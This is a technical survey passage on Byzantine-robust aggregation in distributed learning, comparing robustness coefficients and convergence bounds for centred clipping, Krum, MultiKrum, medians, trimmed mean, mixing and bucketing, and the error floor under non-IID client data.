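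Momentum-based variance reduction adds a correction that removes most of the staleness. Each client computes its gradient at the new and the previous parameters on the same batch, and uses the difference to update its old average. The rate improves to order T^(−2/3), so halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as many rounds. The proof needs the stronger assumption that the gradient on each batch, not only the average gradient, changes smoothly.

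### Centred clipping

The rate is only useful if a (δ_max, c)-robust aggregator exists. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that centred clipping is one. The server starts from a reference point v, usually the previous output, and computes

v_next = v + (1/n) × the sum over all clients of (m_i − v) × min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖).

A vector farther than τ from v is treated as if it were at distance τ, so f Byzantine clients can move the result by at most δτ in one step. A small τ limits the attackers, but it also moves honest vectors toward v, which biases their average. If v is within about ρ of the honest mean, the squared bias is of order ρ⁴/τ² and the attackers' squared effect is at most δ²τ². Setting τ² = ρ²/δ makes both terms of order δρ², which is the best possible order.

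After l steps, the theorem guarantees

E‖v_l − m̄‖² ≤ 3(9.7δ)^l E‖v_0 − m̄‖² + 4000δρ², for δ ≤ 0.1.

The running example has δ = 0.2, so this theorem does not cover it. The theorem does apply with two attackers among 20 clients, but c = 4,000 raises the factor 1 + cδn in the convergence bound from 1 to 8,001. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants. For an arbitrary starting point, their proof is for a slightly different procedure, which uses two thirds of the clients to find a good reference point and then clips the vectors of the remaining third around it. They expect the simpler version to work equally well.

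Choosing the clipping radius τ requires an estimate of ρ, and the guarantee fails if τ is fixed. The 2023 definition, (f, κ)-robustness, requires the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average to be at most κ times the honest vectors' variance, for every input. Xu and colleagues show that centred clipping with a fixed radius has no finite κ. Suppose τ = 10, the server starts at 0, all 16 honest clients send 0 and the four Byzantine clients send 5. No vector is far enough away to be clipped, so the server returns the plain average, 1, after any number of steps. The squared error is 1 but the honest variance is 0, so no finite κ satisfies the definition. The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues excludes this case because its radius shrinks with ρ.

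A radius that adapts to the honest vectors does give a finite κ. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, set

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) × (‖v − m̄‖² + V),

where V is the honest vectors' variance. They prove that κ = 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))) for every δ below one half, which is 4 in the running example. The server usually knows neither m̄ nor V, so in practice it has to estimate them from data that include the attackers' vectors.

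Even with the ideal radius, distant attackers bias the result. If they all lie in the same direction and the server clips no honest vector, the formula of Wang and colleagues gives a squared error of

δ/(1 − 2δ) × V,

or V/3 for δ = 0.2. The bias therefore grows with the Byzantine share and with the differences between honest clients. They propose to discard vectors beyond the radius instead of shortening them, which removes the bias from distant attackers. In one set of tests on handwritten digits, with non-IID data and 5 attackers among 20 clients, their rule kept at least 95% accuracy under each of six attacks. A rule based on the Huber loss, which they show to be equivalent to centred clipping, fell to about 10% under one of them.

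The bias is less serious than it appears in these tests, because δ/(1 − 2δ) is also the smallest κ that any rule can have. A rule that discards distant vectors does better against distant attackers, but on some other input its error relative to V must be at least this large. With IID data, momentum also reduces V to order ασ², so the bias shrinks with the step size. When clients' data differ, V stays above zero, so an error floor remains.

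### Resilient averaging: drift and deviation

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, object that centred clipping needs to know the noise variance and that its guarantee covers too few attackers. Their proof covers older rules, including Krum and the medians, for any f below n/2. They call a rule (f, λ)-resilient averaging if, for every n vectors and every set S of n − f of them,

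‖R − (average of S)‖ ≤ λ × (largest distance between two vectors in S).

The definition involves no probabilities, so one can check it without knowing anything about the gradients. Since it holds for every S, it holds for the honest clients, whichever they are.

The proof follows two quantities. The *drift* is the distance of an honest client's momentum from the honest average, and its expected square settles at order ασ². The *deviation* is the distance of the honest average from the true gradient, the quantity s above. A smaller α reduces the drift but increases the deviation. The loss alone may therefore rise in some rounds, so Farhadkhani and colleagues track a combination,

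E[2F(x_t) + ‖s_t‖²/(8L)],

and choose α of about 12Lγ so that the growth of the deviation does not outweigh the decrease in the loss. With γ of order 1/√T, they obtain

average of E‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ O(√((σ²/T)(1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f)))).

For n = 20, f = 4 and a model with at least 64 parameters, their values of λ give the terms below. For comparison, 1/(n − f) is 0.06.

| Rule | λ | λ²(n − f) |
|---|---|---|
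| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0.5 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 64 |
| Geometric median | 2.03 | 66 |
| Krum (a variant) | 2.15 | 74 |
| Mean around the median | 4 | 256 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5 | 400 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.25 | 1 |

Minimum-diameter averaging has by far the best bound, but the server has to search 4,845 subsets for the most tightly packed one. The factor n − f comes from bounding the largest distance between honest vectors by a sum over all of them, the same crude step as in the Krum proof. This makes the bound worse as clients join at a fixed Byzantine share. For minimum-diameter averaging, the term grows from 4 with 20 clients to 20 with 100. The bound of Karimireddy and colleagues avoids this problem because their definition uses the distance between two typical honest vectors.

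The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that medians and Krum can miss the minimum with no attackers at all, because that result concerns plain gradients. Momentum averages each client's gradients over many rounds, which brings the honest vectors closer together, as a large batch would. The median of values that are close together is also close to their mean. For plain gradients with density 3z⁻⁴, the mean and the median differ by 0.24. With α = 0.01, each client's momentum has a standard deviation of about 0.06. The median of a distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean, so for a large population of clients the gap is at most about 0.06, and it goes to zero as α does.

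The step size in the theorem still depends on σ, as it does in the proof of Karimireddy and colleagues. A poor estimate of σ matters less in the step size than in a clipping radius, because any sufficiently small step size proportional to 1/√T gives the same order of convergence.

In experiments with 5 attackers among 15 or 25 clients, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that α = 0.01 brought the resilient rules close to the accuracy of averaging without attackers, under all four attacks they tried. Without momentum, some attacks did serious damage. Momentum alone was not enough, since a rule that does not satisfy the definition did equally badly with and without it on CIFAR-10. For centred clipping, α = 0.01 protected it against one attack but made it much worse against another, while α = 0.1 worked well in some of the same tests.

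### Fixed and changing attackers

Both momentum proofs assume that the same clients are Byzantine throughout training. The 2017 convergence theorem allows the attackers to change every round, because it applies the 2017 definition to each round separately. That definition requires a guarantee for a single round, whichever clients are Byzantine.

| | Blanchard and colleagues | Karimireddy and colleagues | Farhadkhani and colleagues |
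|---|---|---|---|
| Clients send | Newest gradient | Momentum | Momentum |
| Gradient noise | Vanishes at stationary points; moments up to the fourth bounded | Bounded variance | Bounded variance |
| Attackers' identities | May change every round | Fixed | Fixed |
| Attackers allowed | f < (n − 2)/2, for Krum | f ≤ n/10, for centred clipping | f < n/2 |
| What tends to zero | The gradient, almost surely | The average expected squared gradient | The average expected squared gradient |

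Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the lower bound applies to every algorithm if the attackers can change between rounds and the noise has only a bounded variance. If the attacker in Problem B takes over a new random set of clients each round, the outliers come from all 20 clients, as in Problem A, and keeping a record for each client no longer helps. The 2017 theorem is consistent with this result only because its accuracy condition excludes Problem A, where the gradient is zero at x = 0.18 but the noise is not.

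Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, so that an attacker cannot return under a new name or pose as several clients. Registration does not help if the attacker takes over genuine clients one after another, because the attacker can then feed false gradients into every client's running average until none of the averages is reliable.

An attacker that only alters messages in transit to the server is less dangerous, even if it picks different clients every round. The clients' stored averages remain correct, so the server still receives n − f correct momentums each round. Neither paper considers this case, but the proof of Farhadkhani and colleagues extends to it. The average of the unaltered momentums differs from the average over all n clients by at most f/n times the largest distance between two clients' momentums, so the proof still works with λ replaced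 by λ + f/n and all n clients counted as honest in the noise terms.

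## Krum, MultiKrum and the medians under a worst-case distance bound

Resilient averaging compares a rule's error with the largest distance between two honest vectors, so proofs that use it have an extra factor that grows with the number of clients. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) introduced (f, κ)-robustness, which avoids this factor by using the honest vectors' variance instead. Later proofs also use this definition. For example, *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) uses it to analyse clients that send only part of each gradient.

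### The definition

For a set S of n − f vectors, let x̄_S be their average and V_S their variance, the average of ‖x_i − x̄_S‖² over S. A rule with output R is (f, κ)-robust if

**‖R − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ V_S**

for all vectors x_1, …, x_n and every set S of n − f of them. The server doesn't know who is honest, so in the running example the inequality has to hold for all 4,845 sets of 16 vectors. One of these is the honest set. For that set, the inequality limits how far R can be from the honest average ḡ.

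Nothing in the definition is random. The 2017 proof for Krum ran into trouble because the gradients themselves determine which client Krum picks. Here the inequality holds for every outcome of the draws, so a proof can apply it first and take expectations afterwards:

E‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ κ E[V],

where V is the variance of the honest vectors. This step needs no independence, no symmetry and no moment beyond the variance. With IID data, E[V] is at most σ² for plain gradients, and client momentum makes it smaller.

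If 16 of the 20 vectors are equal, V_S is zero for that set, and the rule has to return their common value whatever the other four are. The plain average doesn't do this, so no finite κ works for it. A robust rule can still be biased. When honest clients send +1 or −1 in nearly equal numbers, the median is about 1 away from their mean. This satisfies the definition if κ is at least about 1, because the variance is also about 1.

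### The smallest possible coefficient

Suppose the server receives 16 zeros and 4 ones. If the zeros are the honest vectors, their variance is zero and the rule has to return 0. But the honest set could also consist of 12 zeros and the 4 ones. Its average is then 1/4 and its variance 3/16, so an output of 0 satisfies the definition only if

(1/4)² ≤ κ × 3/16, or κ ≥ 1/3.

With n − f zeros and f ones, the same calculation gives

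κ ≥ f/(n − 2f)

for every rule. It also shows why attackers have to be a minority. If f is at least n/2, the honest set could consist entirely of zeros or entirely of ones, and no output is right in both cases. The limit exists because four honest clients with unusual data can look exactly like four attackers.

### Krum

*Fixing by Mixing* analyses the version of Krum that ignores f vectors instead of f + 1, so in the running example a candidate's score is the sum of its squared distances to the 16 vectors nearest to it, including itself.

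Let S be any set of 16 vectors. For each x_j in S, the 16 nearest vectors are at least as close as the 16 members of S, so the score of x_j is at most its total squared distance to S. The winning score is no higher than the average score in S, which gives

winning score ≤ (1/16) × the sum of ‖x_i − x_j‖² over all i and j in S = 32 V_S.

The last step uses the fact that the average squared distance between two members of a set, including each member paired with itself, is twice the variance.

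The winner's 16 nearest vectors and the set S have at least 12 members in common. For each common member x_i,

‖R − x̄_S‖² ≤ 2‖R − x_i‖² + 2‖x_i − x̄_S‖².

Averaging over the common members gives

‖R − x̄_S‖² ≤ (2/12)(32 V_S + 16 V_S) = 8 V_S,

and in general κ ≤ 6(n − f)/(n − 2f). The repair of the 2017 theorem used the same two steps, but with expected distances between independent gradients where this proof uses the actual distances.

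Bareilles and colleagues (ICLR 2026) point out that such a κ is only an upper bound on the rule's robustness coefficient κ*, which they define as the largest value that ‖R − x̄_S‖²/V_S can take over all inputs and all sets S. A rule is (f, κ)-robust exactly when κ is at least κ*. A single bad input is enough to establish a lower bound on κ*, while an upper bound requires a proof for all inputs.

They improve Krum's upper bound by replacing the two factors of 2 in the last inequality with 1 + a and 1 + 1/a, for any positive a. The best choice, a = 1/√2, gives

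κ* ≤ (√2 + 1)² (n − f)/(n − 2f),

or 7.77 in the running example. For the 2017 version of Krum, the same argument gives about 8.1, so the difference in counting matters little.

The lower bound uses an example with 9 ones and 11 zeros. Krum picks 0, because each 0 has only 5 ones among its 16 nearest vectors, while each 1 has 7 zeros. If the honest clients sent the 9 ones and 7 of the zeros, and four attackers sent the other zeros, the honest average is 9/16 and the honest variance is 63/256. Krum's squared error is 81/256, so κ* is at least 81/63, or about 1.29.

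### MultiKrum

MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, and practitioners often prefer it to Krum. Bareilles and colleagues give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. They avoid the flaw in the AggregaThor *Supplementary proofs* by bounding the average score of the chosen vectors instead of the worst score.

Let s(x) be Krum's score divided by n − f. The proof has three steps, for any set S of n − f vectors.

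1. **The chosen vectors score well on average.** The m lowest scores have an average no higher than the average score in S, which is at most 2V_S.
2. **A vector with a low score is close to x̄_S.** The argument for Krum works for any vector x, whether or not it wins, and gives ‖x − x̄_S‖² ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) × ((1 + a)s(x) + (1 + 1/a)V_S). Averaging this over the chosen vectors gives the bound of 7.77 for every m.
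3. **With large m, most chosen vectors belong to S.** At most f of them can come from outside. For m = 16, the proof bounds separately what the members of S and the up to 4 outsiders contribute to the error.

In the third step, the members of S contribute at most √V_S to the distance between R and x̄_S. The squared distances of the outsiders from x̄_S add up to at most 78V_S, so the outsiders contribute at most √(4 × 78V_S)/16, or about 1.105√V_S. Together this gives

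κ* ≤ (1 + 1.105)² ≈ 4.43.

The combined bound stays at 7.77 up to m = 9 and then falls to 4.43 at m = 16. (The preprint prints the inequality in its main theorem the wrong way round, but the proof clearly establishes an upper bound.)

The third step is looser than it needs to be. With no attackers and m = n, MultiKrum is the plain average and has no error, yet the formula gives 1. The deviations x_i − x̄_S of all 16 members of S add up to zero. If MultiKrum chooses 12 of them, their deviations add up to minus those of the 4 members it leaves out. The squared length of that sum is at most 4 × 16V_S, so the members of S contribute only ½√V_S, and the bound improves to

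κ* ≤ (0.5 + 1.105)² ≈ 2.58.

If MultiKrum chooses more members of S, both contributions are smaller. The trimmed-mean proof in *Fixing by Mixing* uses this cancellation, but the MultiKrum proof does not.

For a lower bound, Bareilles and colleagues take 4 vectors at −1, 12 at 0 and 4 just below 1. The zeros score best, followed by the vectors just below 1, so MultiKrum with m = 16 averages these two groups and returns about 1/4. If the honest vectors are the zeros and those at −1, their average is −1/4 and their variance is 3/16. The squared distance between MultiKrum's output and the honest average is then about 1/4, which is about 4/3 of the variance. For general n and f, the same construction gives κ* ≥ 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f.

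Whether MultiKrum has a better coefficient than Krum depends on the number of attackers. Bareilles and colleagues state in their abstract that MultiKrum's bounds are never worse than Krum's. This is true of the upper bounds, but in the running example MultiKrum's lower bound is slightly higher, at 1.33 compared with 1.29. The published ranges for the two rules also overlap for every n and f, so they cannot show that either rule is better. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, the sharper bound shows that MultiKrum is better, because it limits MultiKrum's coefficient to at most 0.90, while Krum's is at least 1.20.

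### The medians and the trimmed mean

The geometric median R minimizes the sum of distances to all the vectors, so moving from R to x̄_S cannot reduce that sum. By the triangle inequality, moving from R to x̄_S brings each of the 16 members of S closer by at least ‖R − x̄_S‖ − 2‖x_i − x̄_S‖, and takes each of the other 4 vectors at most ‖R − x̄_S‖ farther away. Adding these up gives

12‖R − x̄_S‖ ≤ 2 × the sum of ‖x_i − x̄_S‖ over S.

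The average distance from x̄_S is at most √V_S, so ‖R − x̄_S‖ ≤ (32/12)√V_S and κ* ≤ 7.11. The general bound on κ* is 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))².

Rules that treat each coordinate separately can be analyzed in one dimension. The squared error and the variance are both sums over coordinates, so a bound that holds in each coordinate also holds for whole vectors, with the same κ. This removes the dependence on the number of parameters d that some earlier bounds had. In one dimension, the coordinate-wise median is the geometric median, so the bound of 7.11 also applies to it. For the trimmed mean, *Fixing by Mixing* proves κ ≤ 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², or 2.67.

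*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses unsquared distances, and its bound for the coordinate-wise median contains an extra factor of √d. With a million parameters, this raises the constant from 2.67 to about 2,670. The factor comes from switching between two norms when combining the coordinates. It is avoidable if we measure the honest vectors' spread by their average distance from the mean, because we can then combine the coordinates by applying the triangle inequality to the vectors of absolute deviations, which does not introduce the factor.

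Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact coefficients of these rules as an open problem. For the two coordinate-wise rules, a short argument that appears in neither their paper nor *Fixing by Mixing* gives the coefficients. Suppose 16 honest numbers have mean 0 and attackers add four more. Raising an input never lowers either rule's output, so the attackers push the output lowest by making all four of their numbers very negative.

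- **Trimmed mean.** The server discards the four attackers and the four largest honest numbers, then averages the 12 smallest honest ones. If their average is −t, the four largest honest numbers average 3t. The variance is therefore at least (12t² + 4 × 9t²)/16 = 3t², and the squared error t² is at most V/3.
- **Coordinate-wise median.** The output is the midpoint of the 6th and 7th smallest honest numbers. If it is −t, the 7 smallest average at most −t and the other 9 at least 7t/9. The variance is then at least 7t²/9, so the squared error is at most 9V/7.

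Both bounds are exact. The trimmed mean's coefficient is f/(n − 2f), the smallest any rule can have. For even n, the coordinate-wise median's coefficient is (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2), the same formula as Krum's lower bound. For n = 20, the input with 9 ones and 11 zeros attains it.

These are the values of κ* for n = 20 and f = 4:

| Rule | Lower bound | Published upper bound | Sharper upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
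| Any rule | 0.33 | | |
| Trimmed mean (4 cut at each end) | 0.33 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.29 | 7.11 | 1.29 |
| Geometric median | 1.29 | 7.11 | |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 (earlier 8) | |
| MultiKrum (m = 16) | 1.33 | 4.43 | 2.58 |

All the coefficients grow quickly as the attackers approach half of the clients. For a Byzantine share of 40%, Xu and colleagues list upper bounds of 18 for Krum and 36 for both the geometric median and the trimmed mean, while the minimum for any rule is 2. The trimmed mean's exact coefficient at that share is also 2, so its published bound is 18 times the exact value.

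### Why fewer attackers do not help Krum

As attackers become rarer, the worst-case error vanishes for the trimmed mean, whose coefficient is about f/n when f is small, but not for Krum or the medians.

Suppose 500 honest clients send −1, another 500 send +1, and a single attacker sends +1. The honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1. The median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1, because the attacker's value makes +1 the majority. Their coefficient is therefore at least 1 with one attacker among 1,001 clients, although the minimum for any rule is about 0.001. The trimmed mean discards one value at each end and returns 1/999.

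Krum is also limited to returning one of the vectors it received. In this example, every received vector is at distance 1 from the honest average, so even the best choice has a squared error equal to the variance. MultiKrum with m = n − f avoids this by averaging most of the vectors, and its sharper upper bound falls to zero in proportion to f/n.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

For the other rules, one can make the vectors more alike before aggregating them. *Fixing by Mixing* introduces nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. In the example with 1,001 clients, the 1,000 vectors nearest to each −1 are 500 at −1 and 500 at +1, so each −1 becomes 0. Each +1 becomes 0.002. Krum or the median then returns one of these two values, and either is almost exactly right.

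The mixing lemma states that if a rule is (f, κ)-robust, the same rule after mixing is (f, κ′)-robust with

**κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) × (κ + 1).**

For the proof, let y_i be the vector that replaces a member x_i of S. It averages n − f vectors, of which at most f lie outside S, so y_i and x̄_S are averages over two sets that share all but at most f members each. Only the unshared members contribute to the difference. The outsiders are among the nearest vectors to x_i, so their total squared distance from x_i is no more than that of S. This gives

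‖y_i − x̄_S‖² ≤ (4f/(n − f)) × (average squared distance from x_i to S).

Averaging over all x_i in S turns the last factor into 2V_S, so the mixed vectors have an average squared distance of at most (8f/(n − f))V_S from the original mean. This average is the sum of their variance and the squared shift in their mean caused by mixing. The robust rule's error is at most κ times the variance, and including the shift raises the factor from κ to κ + 1.

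When f is small compared with n, the new coefficient is of order f/n for any rule whose κ stays bounded. With one attacker among 100 clients, the lemma gives Krum a coefficient of at most 0.56, compared with at least 0.98 without mixing. In the running example, however, 8f/(n − f) is 2, so Krum's upper bound rises from 7.77 to 17.5. The lemma improves Krum's upper bound only if fewer than about 10% of clients are Byzantine. Mixing cannot improve the trimmed mean's worst-case coefficient, which is already the smallest possible.

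Mixing requires the distances between all pairs of vectors, which take on the order of dn² operations to compute. Krum already computes these distances, so adding mixing keeps its number of operations on the same order. The coordinate-wise median alone needs only about dn operations, so when there are many clients, mixing takes up most of the server's time.

### Bucketing

Bucketing takes less computation. The server shuffles the vectors at random, groups them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove that bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest vectors by s. But one Byzantine client can corrupt a bucket's average, so the Byzantine share can grow by a factor of s. If 4 of 20 clients are Byzantine and s = 2, up to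 4 of the 10 buckets can be corrupted, which doubles the Byzantine share from 20% to 40%.

The bucket size therefore depends on how many attackers the rule can handle. Karimireddy and colleagues analyze Krum for Byzantine shares below 1/4 and the medians for shares below 1/2. In the running example, this allows s = 2 for the medians but no bucketing for Krum. They prove that the expected squared error is of order δρ² when s is as large as the rule allows, where δ = f/n and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. This order is the best possible. For the coordinate-wise median, their bound has an extra factor of d, which they suspect comes from how they measure the noise.

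This guarantee is an average over the random shuffles, so bucketing may not help in some rounds. Suppose the vectors form ten identical pairs and the shuffle puts each pair in its own bucket. Averaging within the buckets then leaves the variance unchanged. *Fixing by Mixing* shows that every shuffle has such a bad input, so bucketing cannot guarantee a lower variance in every round, whereas the bound for mixing always holds.

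The same paper compares the two methods on handwritten digits, with 4 attackers among 17 clients and very uneven data. Clients sent momentum, and plain averaging reached 98% accuracy without attackers. The table lists the lowest accuracy across five attacks, using the best accuracy the model reached during training under each attack.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
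| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Mixing helped every rule, although the lemma does not guarantee any improvement with 4 attackers among 17 clients. The trimmed mean has the lowest possible coefficient, yet without mixing it did much worse than the geometric median. The coefficient bounds the error on the worst input relative to the honest variance, and these attacks may produce quite different inputs. *Fixing by Mixing* suggests that an average-case analysis could explain why mixing helps the trimmed mean.

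### Which definitions imply which

A bound on κ also gives the constants in the three older definitions. For n = 20 and f = 4, the table uses 7.77 for Krum and the exact coefficients for the two coordinate-wise rules.

| (f, κ)-robustness implies | Constant or condition | Krum | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (f, λ)-resilient averaging | λ = √(κ/2) | 1.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
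| (δ_max, c)-robust aggregation | c = κn/(2f) | 19.4 | 3.2 | 0.83 |
| (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, for IID data | ‖∇F(x)‖ > √κ σ | 2.8σ | 1.13σ | 0.58σ |

The variance of the honest vectors is at most half the largest squared distance between any two of them, so the resilient averaging coefficient is λ = √(κ/2). With this value, the term λ²(n − f) in the convergence bound of Farhadkhani and colleagues falls from 400 to about 10 for the coordinate-wise median and from 64 to 2.7 for the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean then ranks ahead of minimum-diameter averaging.

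The converse also holds, but with a much worse constant. The largest squared distance is at most 2(n − f) times the variance, so an (f, λ)-resilient rule is (f, κ)-robust with κ = 2(n − f)λ², or 32λ² in the running example.

The definition of robust aggregation allows a squared error of cδρ². As attackers become rarer, c stays bounded only if κ shrinks in proportion to f/n. The trimmed mean's κ does shrink this way, but with 1% attackers, Krum's upper bound of 5.9 on κ gives c = 294.

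The converse requires a rule that does not depend on ρ, a condition that Karimireddy and colleagues add in their bucketing paper. This requirement excludes centred clipping with a radius chosen from ρ. If the rule is also deterministic, applying its guarantee to fixed vectors shows that it is (f, λ)-resilient with λ = √(cf/n).

**Byzantine resilience.** Bareilles and colleagues write that (f, κ)-robustness implies (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. This is true only where the gradient is large enough compared with the noise, as Xu and colleagues make explicit. Since ḡ has expectation ∇F(x), the definition gives

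‖E R − ∇F(x)‖ ≤ √(κ(σ² + G²)),

where G² bounds the variance of the honest clients' true gradients. As in the 2017 theorem, the angle condition follows if ‖∇F(x)‖ is larger than the right-hand side.

The implication fails without this condition. Krum is (f, κ)-robust, but in the earlier example where honest clients send x − 1 or x + 1, its expected output points the wrong way for x between −0.79 and 0.

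The moment condition needs no such restriction. The lengths of ḡ and √V are both at most the root mean square length of the honest vectors, so with IID data

E‖R‖^r ≤ (1 + √κ)^r E‖g_1‖^r for r = 2, 3 and 4.

For Krum and r = 4 the factor is about 206, compared with 2,000 in the direct calculation.

The 2017 definition, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, does not imply (f, κ)-robustness. If a server doubles Krum's output, the inner product with the true gradient also doubles and the moments grow only by constant factors, so the doubled rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient wherever Krum is. But if all 16 honest clients send 1, the server returns 2. The error is then 1 while the honest variance is zero, so no finite κ satisfies (f, κ)-robustness.

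## The error floor when client data are non-IID

An (f, κ)-robust rule has a squared error of at most κ times the variance of the honest vectors. With IID data, client momentum can make this variance arbitrarily small. When clients have different data, their true gradients also differ, and averaging over rounds does not bring those gradients closer. The remaining variance, multiplied by κ, leaves an error floor.

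### How much clients may differ

The simplest way to limit the differences between honest clients is to assume that the variance of their true gradients is at most some constant G² at every x. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) show in *Robust Distributed Learning* that this assumption fails even for least squares. Suppose a model with one parameter x predicts x times its input. One client holds a single example with input 1 and output 0, and another holds one with input 0 and output 1. Their losses are x²/2 and the constant 1/2, so their gradients are x and 0. The variance is x²/4, which exceeds any G² once x is large enough.

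(G, B)-dissimilarity lets the variance grow with the gradient of the average loss:

(average of ‖∇F_i(x) − ∇F(x)‖² over honest clients) ≤ G² + B²‖∇F(x)‖².

In the example, the average gradient is x/2 and its square is also x²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

The term with B vanishes at a stationary point of F, so G² must be at least the variance of the clients' gradients there. B reflects differences in curvature between the clients' losses. In the earlier example of five clients with losses (x − a)²/2, all the losses have the same curvature, so the gradients differ only by constants, which gives B = 0 and G² = 24.

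For convex client losses, Allouah and colleagues derive values of G and B from the curvature. Let L_max be the largest smoothness constant of any honest client, and suppose that the average loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition

‖∇F(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(x) − F_min),

which holds for all μ-strongly convex losses and some non-convex ones. Then G² can be twice the average squared client gradient at the minimum, and B² can be 2L_max/μ − 1. In the two-client example this gives B² = 3, although 1 is enough. If L_max/μ is 100, which is common in regression, it gives 199, far above the limits that follow.

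### From the robustness coefficient to the floor

Suppose that clients send plain gradients with noise variance σ². The expected variance of the honest vectors is then at most σ² + G² + B²‖∇F(x)‖², so a rule with coefficient κ satisfies

E‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ κ(σ² + G² + B²‖∇F(x)‖²).

Ruan and colleagues put this into the smoothness inequality. Leaving out terms with a factor γ², the result is

E[F(x_next)] ≤ F(x) − (γ/2)(1 − κB²)‖∇F(x)‖² + (γ/2)κ(σ² + G²).

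The part of the error that is proportional to the gradient uses up a share κB² of the guaranteed decrease. If κB² is 1 or more, nothing is left and the proof fails. Otherwise, adding up the rounds with a step size proportional to 1/√T gives

average of E‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ O((F(x_0) − F_min + σ²)/((1 − κB²)√T)) + O(κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²)).

The last term is the error floor. Its constant approaches 1 as the steps get smaller. For steps of up to c/L, with c below 1/4, the exact requirement is κB² < (1 − 4c)/(1 + 2c), which approaches κB² < 1 as c approaches 0.

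For n = 20 and f = 4, the coefficients from the previous section give these limits:

| Rule | κ | B² must be below | Floor when B² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean (the minimum for any rule) | 1/3 | 3 | 0.34(σ² + G²) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 9/7 | 0.78 | 1.5(σ² + G²) |
| MultiKrum (m = 16) | 2.58 | 0.39 | 3.5(σ² + G²) |
| Krum | 8 | 1/8 | 40(σ² + G²) |

Krum's κ is 24 times that of the trimmed mean, but at B² = 0.1 its floor is more than 100 times higher because κ also appears in the floor's denominator. The κ values for Krum and MultiKrum are upper bounds, so their actual floors may be much lower. The published bound of 2.67 on the trimmed mean's κ would limit B² to 3/8 instead of 3.

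These bounds apply to an average over rounds. Ruan and colleagues prove that if F also satisfies the PL condition, the last model's expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most a term of order 1/T plus a floor of order κ(σ² + G²)/(μ(1 − κB²)).

### What momentum removes

Now let clients send momentum, with α again the weight on the newest gradient. Ruan and colleagues show that the expected variance V_t of the honest momentums satisfies

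V_t ≤ (1 − α)V_{t−1} + α(G² + B²‖∇F(x_t)‖²) + α²σ².

If the gradient changes slowly, V_t settles at or below G² + B²‖∇F‖² + ασ². The noise term shrinks with α, but the other two do not. With α proportional to the step size, and the step size proportional to 1/√T, they obtain

average of E‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ O((F(x_0) − F_min + (1 + κ)σ²)/((1 − κB²)√T)) + O(κG²/(1 − κB²)).

Momentum therefore removes σ² from the floor and leaves G². (One formula in the preprint's discussion of this result swaps G and B, but the theorems have them in the right places.)

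The constants in the full theorem are much worse than this summary suggests. It sets α = 36γL, requires κB² < 1/56 and gives a floor of

21κG²/(3/8 − 21κB²).

When B = 0, the error floor is 56κG² with momentum and κ(σ² + G²) without it. The theorem therefore guarantees a lower floor with momentum only if σ² is more than 55 times G². For Krum with κ = 8, B² must be below 1/448. Ruan and colleagues note that other parameter choices relax the condition to κB² < 1/28.

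A short argument that does not appear in the preprint gives far better constants. It uses the descent inequality from the first section before the term with ‖R‖² is dropped:

average of ‖∇F‖² + (1 − Lγ) × average of ‖R‖² ≤ 2(F(x_0) − F_min)/(γT) + average of ‖e‖².

Let m̄ be the average of the honest momentums and s = m̄ − ∇F(x) its error. The definition of momentum and L-smoothness give

average of E‖s‖² ≤ (γL/α)² × average of E‖R‖² + ασ²/(n − f),

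apart from a starting term of order 1/(αT). Now set α = 4γL, which makes the first factor 1/16, and split the error as ‖e‖² ≤ 1.1‖R − m̄‖² + 11‖s‖². The last part contributes at most 11/16 of the average of ‖R‖², and for γ ≤ 1/(4L) the left side of the inequality absorbs it. Bounding ‖R − m̄‖² by κV_t leaves

**(1 − 1.1κB²) × average of E‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ 1.1κG² + O(1/√T).**

The condition is now κB² < 0.9, and for B = 0 the floor is 1.1κG². Increasing α relative to γL can bring the factor 1.1 arbitrarily close to 1. When B = 0 and there is noise, the guaranteed floor is therefore lower with momentum than without it if the ratio of α to γL is large enough.

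### The breakdown point

For the minimum coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 means fB² < n − 2f, or

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

With 4 attackers among 20 clients, this condition becomes B² < 3, the limit in the table. Allouah and colleagues prove that if the condition fails, no algorithm can guarantee any bound on the error. They call 1/(2 + B²) the breakdown point. It falls from one half at B = 0 to one third at B² = 1 and one fifth at B² = 3.

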